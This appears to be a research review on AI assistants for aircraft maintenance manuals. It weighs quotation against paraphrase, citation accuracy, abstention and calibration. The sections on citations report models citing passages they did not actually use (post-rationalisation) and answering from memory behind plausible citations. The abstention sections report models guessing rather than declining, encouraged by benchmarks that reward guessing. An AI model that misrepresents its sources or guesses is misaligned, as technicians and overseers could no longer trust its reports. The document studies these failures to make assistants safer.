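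A much larger FAA study surveyed 941 maintenance personnel in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States, and tested ways of preventing language errors. According to AeroSafety World, the researchers were surprised that simplified English "had no consistent effect" for non-native speakers outside the United States. A glossary and a bilingual coach did not help significantly either. Only translation into the reader's own language consistently reduced misunderstanding, and it worked as well with the technical terms left in English as with everything translated.

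This suggests that translation could help many technicians more than simpler English. But the study is from the mid-2000s, so it did not test translations by a language model. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), on manuals for farm machinery, cites an international standard recommending that translators who know the product review each translation. It finds that none of the standards it covers addresses machine translation. An organisation with many readers of one language would do better to have a translation checked and approved in advance, which the assistant could then quote.

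Most of these trials measured how well people answered questions, which is only a rough guide to how well they do the work. Chervak and Drury (2003) had experienced and inexperienced people do an easy and a difficult job on a small engine. Participants made fewer errors with simplified instructions than with the original text, but more errors with a hybrid of the two. Experience did not change the effect, so the trial does not support the idea that novices gain more from simple wording. The benefit is also uncertain, because Jahchan and colleagues list a 1996 thesis by Chervak, also on performing a maintenance procedure, among the trials with no significant result, and the 2003 article may report the same experiment.

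### What a rewrite can lose

A paraphrase can sound natural and use the right terms but still change what the technician does. All the lines in this table are invented, including the lines quoted from the manual.

| What changes | Manual | Rewrite | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Post-mod units: tighten the nut to 60 N·m." | "Tighten the nut to 60 N·m." | An unmodified unit gets a third too much torque |
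| Negation | "Do not use the nut again, even if it is stiff." | "Use the nut again only if it is stiff." | The technician tests the old nut and refits it |
| Unit | "60 N·m" | "60 foot-pounds" | The torque is about 81 N·m |
| Order | "Make sure that the new nut resists turning by hand. Then tighten it." | "Tighten the new nut and make sure that it resists turning by hand." | A faulty nut passes, because any tightened nut resists |
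| Force of "must" | "You must install a new nut." | "Install a new nut where possible." | With no new nut in stock, the technician reuses the old one |

Software can catch the changed unit by comparing numbers and units with the source. The changed order is much harder to detect because both actions are still there. A simple check can also miss an omitted condition, since the manual contains the words "tighten the nut to 60 N·m".

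*MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, measures a similar loss, which it calls underinformative simplification. An answer scores badly if vague wording replaces a threshold, a timeline or a next step, so that readers can't judge their situation for themselves. The test scores factual accuracy separately, and an answer can get the top mark for accuracy while being highly uninformative. "Tighten the nut firmly" would be an example in maintenance.

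Omissions are particularly hard to notice. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a constructed example about a diabetes drug that can be dangerous if the patient keeps taking it while ill and vomiting. The altered answer still recommends the drug but leaves out the rules for sick days. An automatic check rejected this example as a test case because the answer's last line still mentioned the missing rules, which made the gap obvious. A paraphrase that drops a warning would not usually leave such a clue, so an instruction like "Tighten the nut to 60 N·m" would look complete.

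Automatic graders have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines how language models that grade clinical notes check what is in the note but overlook what is missing. Its grading guide counts an omission as critical if it could change treatment or remove a safety net, which would be a good rule for maintenance too. But under the guide, graders should not penalise information that appears in a different order, which is reasonable for a clinical note but unsafe for a procedure. A maintenance organisation therefore couldn't adopt a clinical checklist unchanged.

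A fluent paraphrase may also remove a natural safeguard, because a mechanic who reads a clear but wrong sentence has no reason to ask for help or look puzzled. In the FAA language study, those were the most common ways people discovered a language error, usually well before any maintenance error.

### From quotation to free rewriting

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measures what readers gain and lose as answers move away from the source text, and defines five types of answer. In the table, *u* is a sentence in the answer and *Q* is the quoted source text behind it.

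| Type | Relation to the source | In the brake-nut case |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Passages from the source and nothing else | The installation and removal passages |
| Quoted | Exact quotations joined by a few other words | The manual's instruction is "Post-mod units: tighten the nut to 60 N·m", with the warning "Do not use it again." |
| Paraphrased | The same information in new words (*Q* ⇔ *u*) | "Torque the nut to 45 N·m on unmodified units and 60 N·m on modified ones. Throw the old nut away after removal and never reuse it." |
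| Entailed | No more information than the source, possibly less (*Q* ⇒ *u*) | "Modified units need 60 N·m." |
| Abstractive | May add claims without a source | "Modified units need 60 N·m, in two stages." |

The manual fully supports the entailed answer, but that answer leaves out the new nut. A true paraphrase has to keep everything. When brevity is the goal, a model will tend to give entailed answers instead.

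Thirty-one crowd workers rated seven systems' answers to 480 questions, with at least one system for each type of answer. The questions were ordinary web searches, requests to explain something to a child, puzzles that combined several facts, and medical questions. As the answers became freer, ratings for fluency and usefulness rose, usefulness by as much as 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The usefulness ratings reflect the impressions of workers who could not necessarily tell whether an answer was correct.

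Rewording alone brought little benefit. Paraphrased answers averaged 60 words, against 57 for quoted ones, and each sentence took over 40% longer to check. On the medical and multi-fact questions, readers found paraphrases no more useful than quotations. Entailed answers, which could leave things out and draw conclusions, brought a larger improvement and averaged 33 words. But leaving things out and drawing conclusions are the riskiest changes to make to a maintenance procedure.

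Even a sensible summary can lose a condition this way. In one example from the study, the quoted source recommends a blood test for diabetes at least twice a year, or as often as the doctor advises. The entailed version leaves out the part about the doctor's advice.

Quotation clearly fell short on two kinds of question. For explanations to a child, usefulness rose steadily as the wording became simpler, which gives some support for rewording a source that is too hard for the reader. On questions that required combining several facts, about half of the quoted answers that readers marked down gave the facts without the conclusion. The brake-nut question that needs both a manual and a service bulletin is a question of this second kind.

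Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations when the stakes are high and the source is already in a usable form. When the source needs rewriting, as medical records do for patients, they recommend paraphrased or entailed answers but still want an expert to check them. Maintenance steps usually fit the case for quotation, while explanations for trainees are closer to the case for paraphrase.

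### Repairing a paraphrase

An assistant could instead write freely and then correct anything the source does not support. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways to do this. They took 916 generated answers that a detector had flagged, and software split these into 7,926 claims. A language model judged 3,014 of the claims to be unsupported. The three repairs were:

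- deleting the claim
- replacing it with the closest text from the source, or deleting it if the replacement failed a second check
- having a model rewrite it, then trying source text and finally deletion if the rewrite failed

The researchers used the verdicts of three models to measure accuracy. One of these models, Qwen, had also checked the claims, so the researchers added two judges from other model families, Llama and Gemma. The last three columns show, for each judge, the percentage-point drop in the share of answers judged to contain unsupported content.

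| Repair | Claims retained | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Repairs that kept more of the answer improved the score less. The ranking of the repairs is more reliable than the exact scores, because the three judges often disagreed and each flagged most of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Qwen judged that 65.2% of rewritten answers still contained something unsupported. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful.

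Deleting flagged claims scores best partly because a shorter answer has fewer claims that can be marked wrong. Judging a maintenance assistant by that score would be dangerous. If the search misses the removal task, the retrieved text doesn't support "fit a new nut", and deleting that instruction improves the score but removes the only mention of the new nut. Mistaken repairs were common in the study. Human annotators had not marked a problem in about 60% of the flagged claims that could be compared with their notes, and the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers.

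Replacing a step with the closest source text can introduce an error, because that text may be about something else. In one case, a sentence about a restaurant's menu replaced a claim about its ambience. The brake-nut lines for modified and unmodified units are so similar that software could easily swap them. Rewriting did better in an example about browser settings. It corrected the name of a section but did not restore the step number or the detail that the section was on the right-hand side.

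If a check finds a problem in a paraphrased step, a maintenance assistant should discard the whole paraphrase and show the manual's step with its conditions and warnings. Correcting individual claims is better suited to explanations, where losing a sentence does less harm.

### Explaining and quoting in the same answer

A mixed answer lets the assistant explain things in its own words but gives every step, value and warning as a quotation. For the brake nut, it could look like this:

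| Part of the answer | Content |
|---|---|
| From the manual | "Pre-mod units: tighten the nut to 45 N·m. Post-mod units: tighten the nut to 60 N·m." "WARNING: Discard the self-locking nut after removal. Do not use it again." |
| The assistant's explanation | "The value depends on whether your brake unit has the modification. The warning comes from the removal task, but it also matters when you install the unit." |

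The quotation and the explanation should look different and have clear labels. European machinery law similarly requires manuals to carry the words "Original instructions" or "Translation of the original instructions". The quotation should usually come first, because a technician who glances at the screen for ten seconds may not read any further. If the question is why a step exists, the explanation can come first, with the supporting passage underneath.

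The explanation should contain no values or commands. Software can enforce part of this by rejecting any explanation that contains a digit or unit, and constrained quotation can protect the text quoted from the manual. A sentence such as "this warning is mainly for worn nuts" is harder to detect because it contains no number or command, yet it still undermines the warning it explains.

The evidence for this mixed format is indirect. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, quotations were the quickest kind of generated answer to check, and a mixed answer limits the slower checking to a few sentences that the technician does not act on directly. The FAA study found that technical terms could stay in English within a translation, which also suggests that readers can cope with a mixture. However, the hybrid instructions in the engine trial increased errors. They combined two styles within the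 instructions, whereas a mixed answer leaves the instructions unchanged, but the result is still a good reason not to alternate between quotation and paraphrase from one sentence to the next.

A bigger risk may be that technicians read only the explanation, because it is easier. None of these studies tested mixed answers on technicians, but a trial would be fairly simple to run. Groups of technicians could do the same job with quotations only, paraphrases only or mixed answers, while observers count errors on the equipment. In some mixed answers, the explanation should contradict the quotation, to measure how often technicians notice.

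The format works less well for a technician who can't read the quoted language. A machine translation of a step can lose a condition or a "not", like any other paraphrase. If no approved translation exists, the assistant can show its own, labeled, next to the original to help the technician follow the text. A colleague who reads both languages should confirm the step before anyone carries it out.

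## Do citations make answers safer?

A citation lets a technician check an answer, but it makes the answer safer only if someone checks it. When researchers showed internet users answers with sources, the users looked at the sources for about one answer in ten. Checking also takes more care than it seems to, because current models often cite a real, relevant page that supports only part of the sentence.

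### What a citation can get right

In a good citation, the cited passage exists, it supports the claim, and the model used it to write the claim. In a closed library of manuals, software can guarantee that the passage exists by checking each citation against the list of stored pages. It is much harder to establish that the passage supports the claim or that the model used it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the passage supports the claim. Their definition of a *faithful* citation is stricter. If *s* is a statement and *A* is the set of retrieved passages, a citation of passage *a* for *s* is faithful if:

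- *a* is in *A*
- *a* supports *s*
- *a* had a causal influence on *s*

An answer can therefore be faithful, in the sense of agreeing with the retrieved text, while its citation is not.

Suppose an assistant tells a technician not to reuse the brake nut and cites the removal warning. The citation is faithful if the model took the instruction from that warning. If the model instead relied on having learned in training that self-locking nuts are for single use, and then found a page to support the instruction, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. The technician sees the same sentence and link in both cases.

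Even a citation with all three properties may point to a passage for a different aircraft or modification state.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score citation support with two measures. *Citation recall* penalises sentences that lack support, and *citation precision* penalises citations that don't provide it:

recall = (sentences that their citations fully support) / (all sentences)

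precision = (citations that fully support their sentence) / (all citations)

Here is an invented four-sentence answer to the brake-nut question.

| Sentence | Cited page | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not use the old nut again." | Removal task | Full |
| "On a modified unit, tighten the new nut to 60 N·m." | Installation task | Full |
| "On an unmodified unit, tighten it to 45 N·m in two stages." | Installation task | Partial, because the page doesn't mention stages |
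| "Make sure that the new nut resists turning by hand." | None | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations give full support, so precision is 67%. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a large annual test that also gives half a point for partial support. By that method, recall is 2.5/4, or about 63%, and precision is 2.5/3, or about 83%.

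Like other measures of support, these two ignore omissions, so an answer with only the second sentence would score 100% on both.

The scores also depend on who does the grading. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), automatic grading agreed with human grading 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports that human graders tended to choose "no support" where GPT-4o chose "partial support". Newer automatic graders still make many mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well eight models judged whether a source supported a claim. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with no model clearly ahead. The test was deliberately hard, since fewer than a fifth of its citations supported their claims.

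### Citing what the model already knew

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for cited answers. The model first answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. Because the phrase added no new information, they took a citation of the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

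The model cited the altered passage for the same phrase 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random passage.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found much lower rates. When they added words from the model's answer to a relevant passage it had not cited, the model then cited that passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

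They also ran the same test without the planted words as a control. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model had cited all of these before planting, and a loose count shows it still citing 79% to 90% of them afterward. Counting only citations for the claim in question gives 11% to 20%. The original study reported no such control for its 55%.

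Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered passage, because it does contain the planted words. Their results are therefore better evidence that citations follow wording than that the answers came from memory. Citations that follow wording are still a concern for manuals, where dozens of tasks may repeat the same sentence about different parts.

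Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, changed it to a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory. For example, when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

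Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The rate tended to rise with model size in the one family where the researchers compared sizes. It also rose when the false number was less plausible, so it partly reflects sensible rejection of implausible numbers. When the false number was off by only two to five years, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models tested. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

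An unfaithful citation does a technician little harm while the model's memory matches the manual, but it becomes dangerous when the manual changes. A model that learned a torque value from an old revision could repeat it and cite the new page. In the test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory for 13.2% of the claims it could produce without any passages, compared with 2.9% of the others. The risk may therefore be greatest for common aircraft whose old manuals were in the training data.

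Abbas and colleagues found that automatic support checkers were no better than guessing at spotting claims a model had made from memory. They argue that this is inevitable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That may be true in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result. They had removed the original number from the passages, so the checkers missed a plain contradiction. A simple search for the number would have done far better. For the same Qwen model, the claimed number appeared in the cited passages for none of the 35 cited claims from memory and for 96.5% of those drawn from the passages.

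A maintenance assistant should search the cited page for every value in its answer and block any value that isn't there. This search would not catch a value that is on the page but applies to the wrong modification state, but it takes almost no compute.

The cited pages may not include everything that influenced an answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which a model cited exactly the right two documents out of ten. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. An organisation that may have to investigate an error should therefore keep a record of everything the search returned.

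### How well current citations support claims

*Verifiable by Construction* is the published test closest to answering from a fixed set of manuals. It used four clinical guidelines. In the full comparison, fourteen models from six vendors answered 222 questions and supported each claim with a quotation. The table shows eight of those models. The last column also includes claims for which another model found full support when it searched the same guideline sections again.

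| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Including support found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
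| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the stronger models' failures came from quoting too little rather than from making things up. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, so a reader could not use it to confirm the timing.

Longer sentences tended to have weaker support, though sentence length explained only part of the difference between models. Most models did somewhat better when asked for quotations that covered every point in a sentence. A maintenance assistant should quote support for every point and put one fact in each sentence. Real questions may be harder, because a model wrote the test questions from the guidelines and the guidelines answered every one.

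Results on the open web are worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models write research reports with links. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts. The scoring may be a little harsh because it matched each uncited sentence to the next citation in the passage, which may have applied only to a later sentence.

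As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. A maintenance assistant that looks up one torque value should be at the safer end of this range, but one that runs dozens of searches to investigate a fault may not be.

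These percentages depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another evaluation that found citation accuracy of 78% to 94%. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) reported average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5% for AI search engines. Comparing these figures is a poor way to measure progress because the questions and grading rules differed.

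Lawyers, like technicians, must work from text that is currently in force, and some companies told them that searching real documents would avoid hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without the legal search. The figures are out of date because the tools have had more than two years to improve, but they are still a good reason to ask a vendor for test results.

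### What readers do with citations

Readers seem to trust an answer slightly more when it has a citation, and they rarely check the citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people from an online research panel each asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers did not recruit technicians. They randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions.

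Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. Answers with random citations were trusted less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the effect in their statistical model is very small. Adding a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and making it random lowered trust by 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13.

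Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), though checking only meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. More than half of the participants who were shown citations never did this. Those who saw five citations were more likely to check at least once than those who saw one (58% against 25%), possibly because a row of numbers is easier to hit with a mouse.

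People who checked an answer tended to trust it less, but the study can't show which caused the other. Participants who discovered a random citation did not trust later answers less. If technicians behave the same way, finding one bad citation won't make them more careful for the rest of the shift.

A simple calculation shows how citations could make things worse. Let *r* be the share of wrong answers that a technician would act on without checking, *c* the share of answers they check and *d* the share of errors that a check reveals. If checking is unrelated to whether the answer is wrong, the share of wrong answers they act on is:

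*r*(1 − *cd*)

If technicians use citations to check 10% of answers, and checking catches 80% of errors, citations stop 8% of the errors that would otherwise reach the aircraft. But if citations also make technicians 9% more likely to act on an answer, that benefit disappears. If technicians check every answer, citations stop 80% of those errors, and the extra trust matters much less. The 80% is a guess, and technicians who check when something looks odd would catch more errors than this calculation implies.

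The study measured trust rather than reliance because participants didn't have to act on the answers, so it can't show whether sources stop people from following wrong advice. A technician doing a repair has more reason to check an answer than someone paid two dollars to question a chatbot, but is also under more time pressure.

A visible contradiction might prompt more checking than a link does. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the largest Qwen model gave the altered number but added that the source looked wrong in about a quarter of its cases. The smaller models almost never did this. A similar message in a hangar could expose a misprint in the manual, or it could lead a technician to distrust a correct new value because the model remembers the old one. The experiments had no readers, so they don't show which would happen more often.

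### Trials with technical documents

Maas, Smit and Linden's *EngineTalk* describes an assistant for diesel-engine crews on Dutch navy ships. The assistant searches thousands of pages of manuals and about ten years of maintenance records. Crew members who tried it in feedback sessions during development were enthusiastic and agreed that it found information much faster. They found its answers more acceptable with a direct link to the source.

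The sessions produced no figures on errors, time saved or how often the crews opened those links. The team had planned a fuller evaluation but found the data too difficult to gather. In the sessions, answers improved greatly when the system had details of the person's ship and its engine configuration. The system had trouble with numbers such as valve pressures and oil temperatures, which are the values a technician is most likely to look up. The developers also worried about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, so they encouraged crews to read the source.

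Other trials are less relevant to maintenance. *RAG in the Aerospace Domain* (Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova, 2026) describes an assistant for more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and mission reports. According to its user studies, the assistant worked for both technical and non-technical users, but finding a lesson from an old mission tolerates more error than finding a torque value. *Evaluation of User Experience with RAG-based Chatbots for Searching Documentation* (Vještica, Akik and colleagues, 2025) presents employees' opinions of a chatbot at a medium-sized company and notes that such evaluations are still limited. Opinions can show whether people will use an assistant, but users may be satisfied because they didn't notice its mistakes.

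### Making a check cheap

A source is easiest to check when the assistant shows an image of the page beside the answer, with the relevant line highlighted. The technician can read it in seconds without opening the document, and the image preserves the table headings. If the assistant instead links to the front of a 40-page task, the technician still has to find the right line.

| Design | Mistakes it makes easier to see | What can still go wrong |
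|---|---|---|
| Link to the document | Any, but only after a search | The technician doesn't open it |
| Page image with the line highlighted | A wrong number, a missing "not", the wrong table column | The highlight draws attention away from a warning elsewhere |
| Revision and effectivity beside the line | A withdrawn value, or a value for another aircraft | The technician doesn't know the unit's modification state |
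| Required look before sign-off | Any of these, if the technician reads the page | The look becomes a routine click |
| No values in the generated text | A wrong value, because the technician reads it from the page | The technician reads the wrong line |

An assistant can combine these designs. The highlight should cover each torque's condition as well as its value.

Precise highlighting depends on how the organisation loads its documents. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) divided European drone rules by hand, so that each passage matches one rule and a known range of pages. They handled tables separately to keep footnotes attached. Their system can also log the passages behind each answer for later review. Dividing a whole aircraft manual by hand would be a huge job, but an organisation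 could start with the tasks where an error would be most dangerous.

Requiring technicians to look at the source would add little time. The technicians in the helicopter study looked at their document for about 11 seconds at a time. At that rate, the 37 trips to the documentation in webAI's engine-change example would add about seven minutes to a job that takes many hours.

The serious objection is that people will click without reading. Over 30% of licensed engineers in the Australian survey had signed off a task before it was complete, so some would surely dismiss a page without reading it. Ding and colleagues saw no decline in checking over ten questions, but their checks were voluntary and the session took about 17 minutes, so their result is weak evidence of how people would treat the two-hundredth compulsory check of the month. The click also creates a record that the technician "saw"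 the page, which an employer could use against them after an accident even if the page was badly designed.

Requiring fewer checks would help, for instance only for torques, limits and warnings on critical tasks. Each check should also require something the technician can get only by looking. Before showing a torque, the assistant could ask for the modification number on the brake unit's plate. It could then display the manual's lines without repeating the value in its own words, so the technician has to read them to get the number. A technician could still overlook the warning about the nut, so the warning should be above the torque.

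An organisation can test whether technicians still check citations carefully by planting wrong ones in training exercises, away from real aircraft. If technicians catch most of them in the first week but few three months later, the extra click to check a citation has become routine and offers little protection.

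## Can an assistant tell when the documents do not answer the question?

Current assistants often can't tell when the documents do not answer the question, and they do worst when the question leaves out a needed fact. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a search tool and asked them questions that had no proper answer. The best model declined for the right reason 42.9% of the time. When the question lacked a needed fact, no model did so more than 11.6% of the time. The brake-nut question lacks such a fact because the technician has not given the modification state.

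### Five ways the documents can fall short

| Case | What the search returns | In the brake-nut case |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant text | Nothing on the subject | The library has no manual for this brake unit |
| Text for another configuration | The right kind of step for the wrong equipment | Only the passage on unmodified units, though this one is modified |
| Conflicting revisions | Two editions that disagree | 60 N·m in one edition and 65 N·m in the next |
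| A missing fact | Everything except something about the equipment | Both torques, but not the modification state |
| A question outside the procedure | The right procedure, with no step for what the technician reports | "The new nut turns freely by hand" |

The last case is the one behind forced mapping, where models abstained correctly between 27% and 81% of the time.

In every case but the first, the retrieved text looks useful. Even text about a different part can look useful. Jo gives the example of two Boeing tasks, "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal", which are in different places in the manual.

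The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to abstain, but this seems to help mainly when the evidence is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compared prompts on small models. According to a summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an explicit instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The same summary mentions another benchmark in which models answered too readily when their evidence conflicted.

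A question can also be partly answerable. If a technician asks for the torque and the thread lubricant, and the manual specifies only the torque, the assistant should give the torque and abstain on the lubricant. Most tests score one decision per question, so they don't measure whether an assistant can do this.

Limiting the library to current documents for the right aircraft prevents some of these cases, but it can't supply a modification state that nobody has recorded.

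### When is the retrieved text enough?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a question *Q* and its retrieved text *C* have *sufficient context* if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. This test needs no answer key, so an assistant can apply it while a technician is waiting.

For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer "What country does Ali live in?", because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

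The definition is too loose for maintenance. When a question has several possible meanings, the text is sufficient if it distinguishes them and answers each one. The two brake-nut passages arguably do that, but the technician still can't set the torque wrench without knowing the modification state. The definition also allows the text to be wrong, so a withdrawn value counts as sufficient. So does the value for unmodified units if the software lost the heading that limits it to them.

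Language models can apply the test fairly accurately. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, and a smaller, cheaper model agreed on 88%.

Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining every time the context is insufficient, because the leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of those answers came from memory, and some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Their argument is good for a general search engine but poor for a maintenance assistant, where little is lost by withholding a torque value that has no approved source, even if the model remembers it correctly.

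### Calibration and the risk–coverage curve

An assistant could also estimate its confidence in each answer and give only the answers above a threshold. Researchers call this *selective answering*, and whether it works depends on how reliable the confidence estimates are.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

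Selective answering requires a system to report lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

Two quantities describe the result at any threshold:

coverage = (answers given) / (questions asked)

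risk = (wrong answers given) / (answers given)

The *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls. The table gives the values for ten invented answers, sorted from most to least confident. Each row shows the coverage and risk if the assistant gives that answer and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Right | 10% | 0% |
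| 95% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 93% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 90% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 85% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 70% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 60% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 50% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 40% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

This assistant is slightly overconfident, with an average confidence of 76% when 70% of its answers are right. A confidence threshold of 70% lets through seven answers, of which only one is wrong. Suppose the wrong one is "45 N·m" for a modified unit, which the model copied accurately from the passage on unmodified units. High confidence would be expected because the figure matches that passage. To block that answer, the organisation would have to raise the threshold above 90%, which would also block three right answers.

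*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that this problem is general. Whether an answer is right is separate from whether the question can be answered at all, and a single confidence threshold captures only the first.

### Why models guess

The usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers select models partly by these scores. Adding a search tool doesn't change the incentive, because a guess still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

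A penalty for errors would change it. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, with a penalty of 3 above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 above 90%. If an organisation judged a wrong torque to be 999 times as bad as a right one is good, the assistant should answer only above 99.9% confidence.

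Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust when it chooses to answer. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions and no documents. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" is therefore weak protection on its own.

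The argument shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues also trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text but has no pattern from which to learn one-off facts. They acknowledge that error rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though most benchmarks still reward guessing.

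Developers can build the penalty into training instead. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained on prompts containing one sentence on how much an abstention was worth. It abstains with a fixed "I don't know", which software can detect by exact match. A maintenance assistant would benefit from a fixed signal like this however it was trained, because the surrounding software could then reliably keep a value off the screen when the assistant abstains.

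### Agreement and other signals

Asking a model for its confidence takes little computation, but the penalty experiment suggests that the figure will often be too high. Another way to estimate confidence is to compare several answers to the same question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that these answers tend to differ when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

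In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them inconsistent, the system abstained. The questions in this comparison didn't mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
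|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, coverage fell from 93% to 56% and risk from about 47% to 25%. That is a large improvement from a very simple check, but an assistant that gets a quarter of its answers wrong is still too unreliable to use for torque values.

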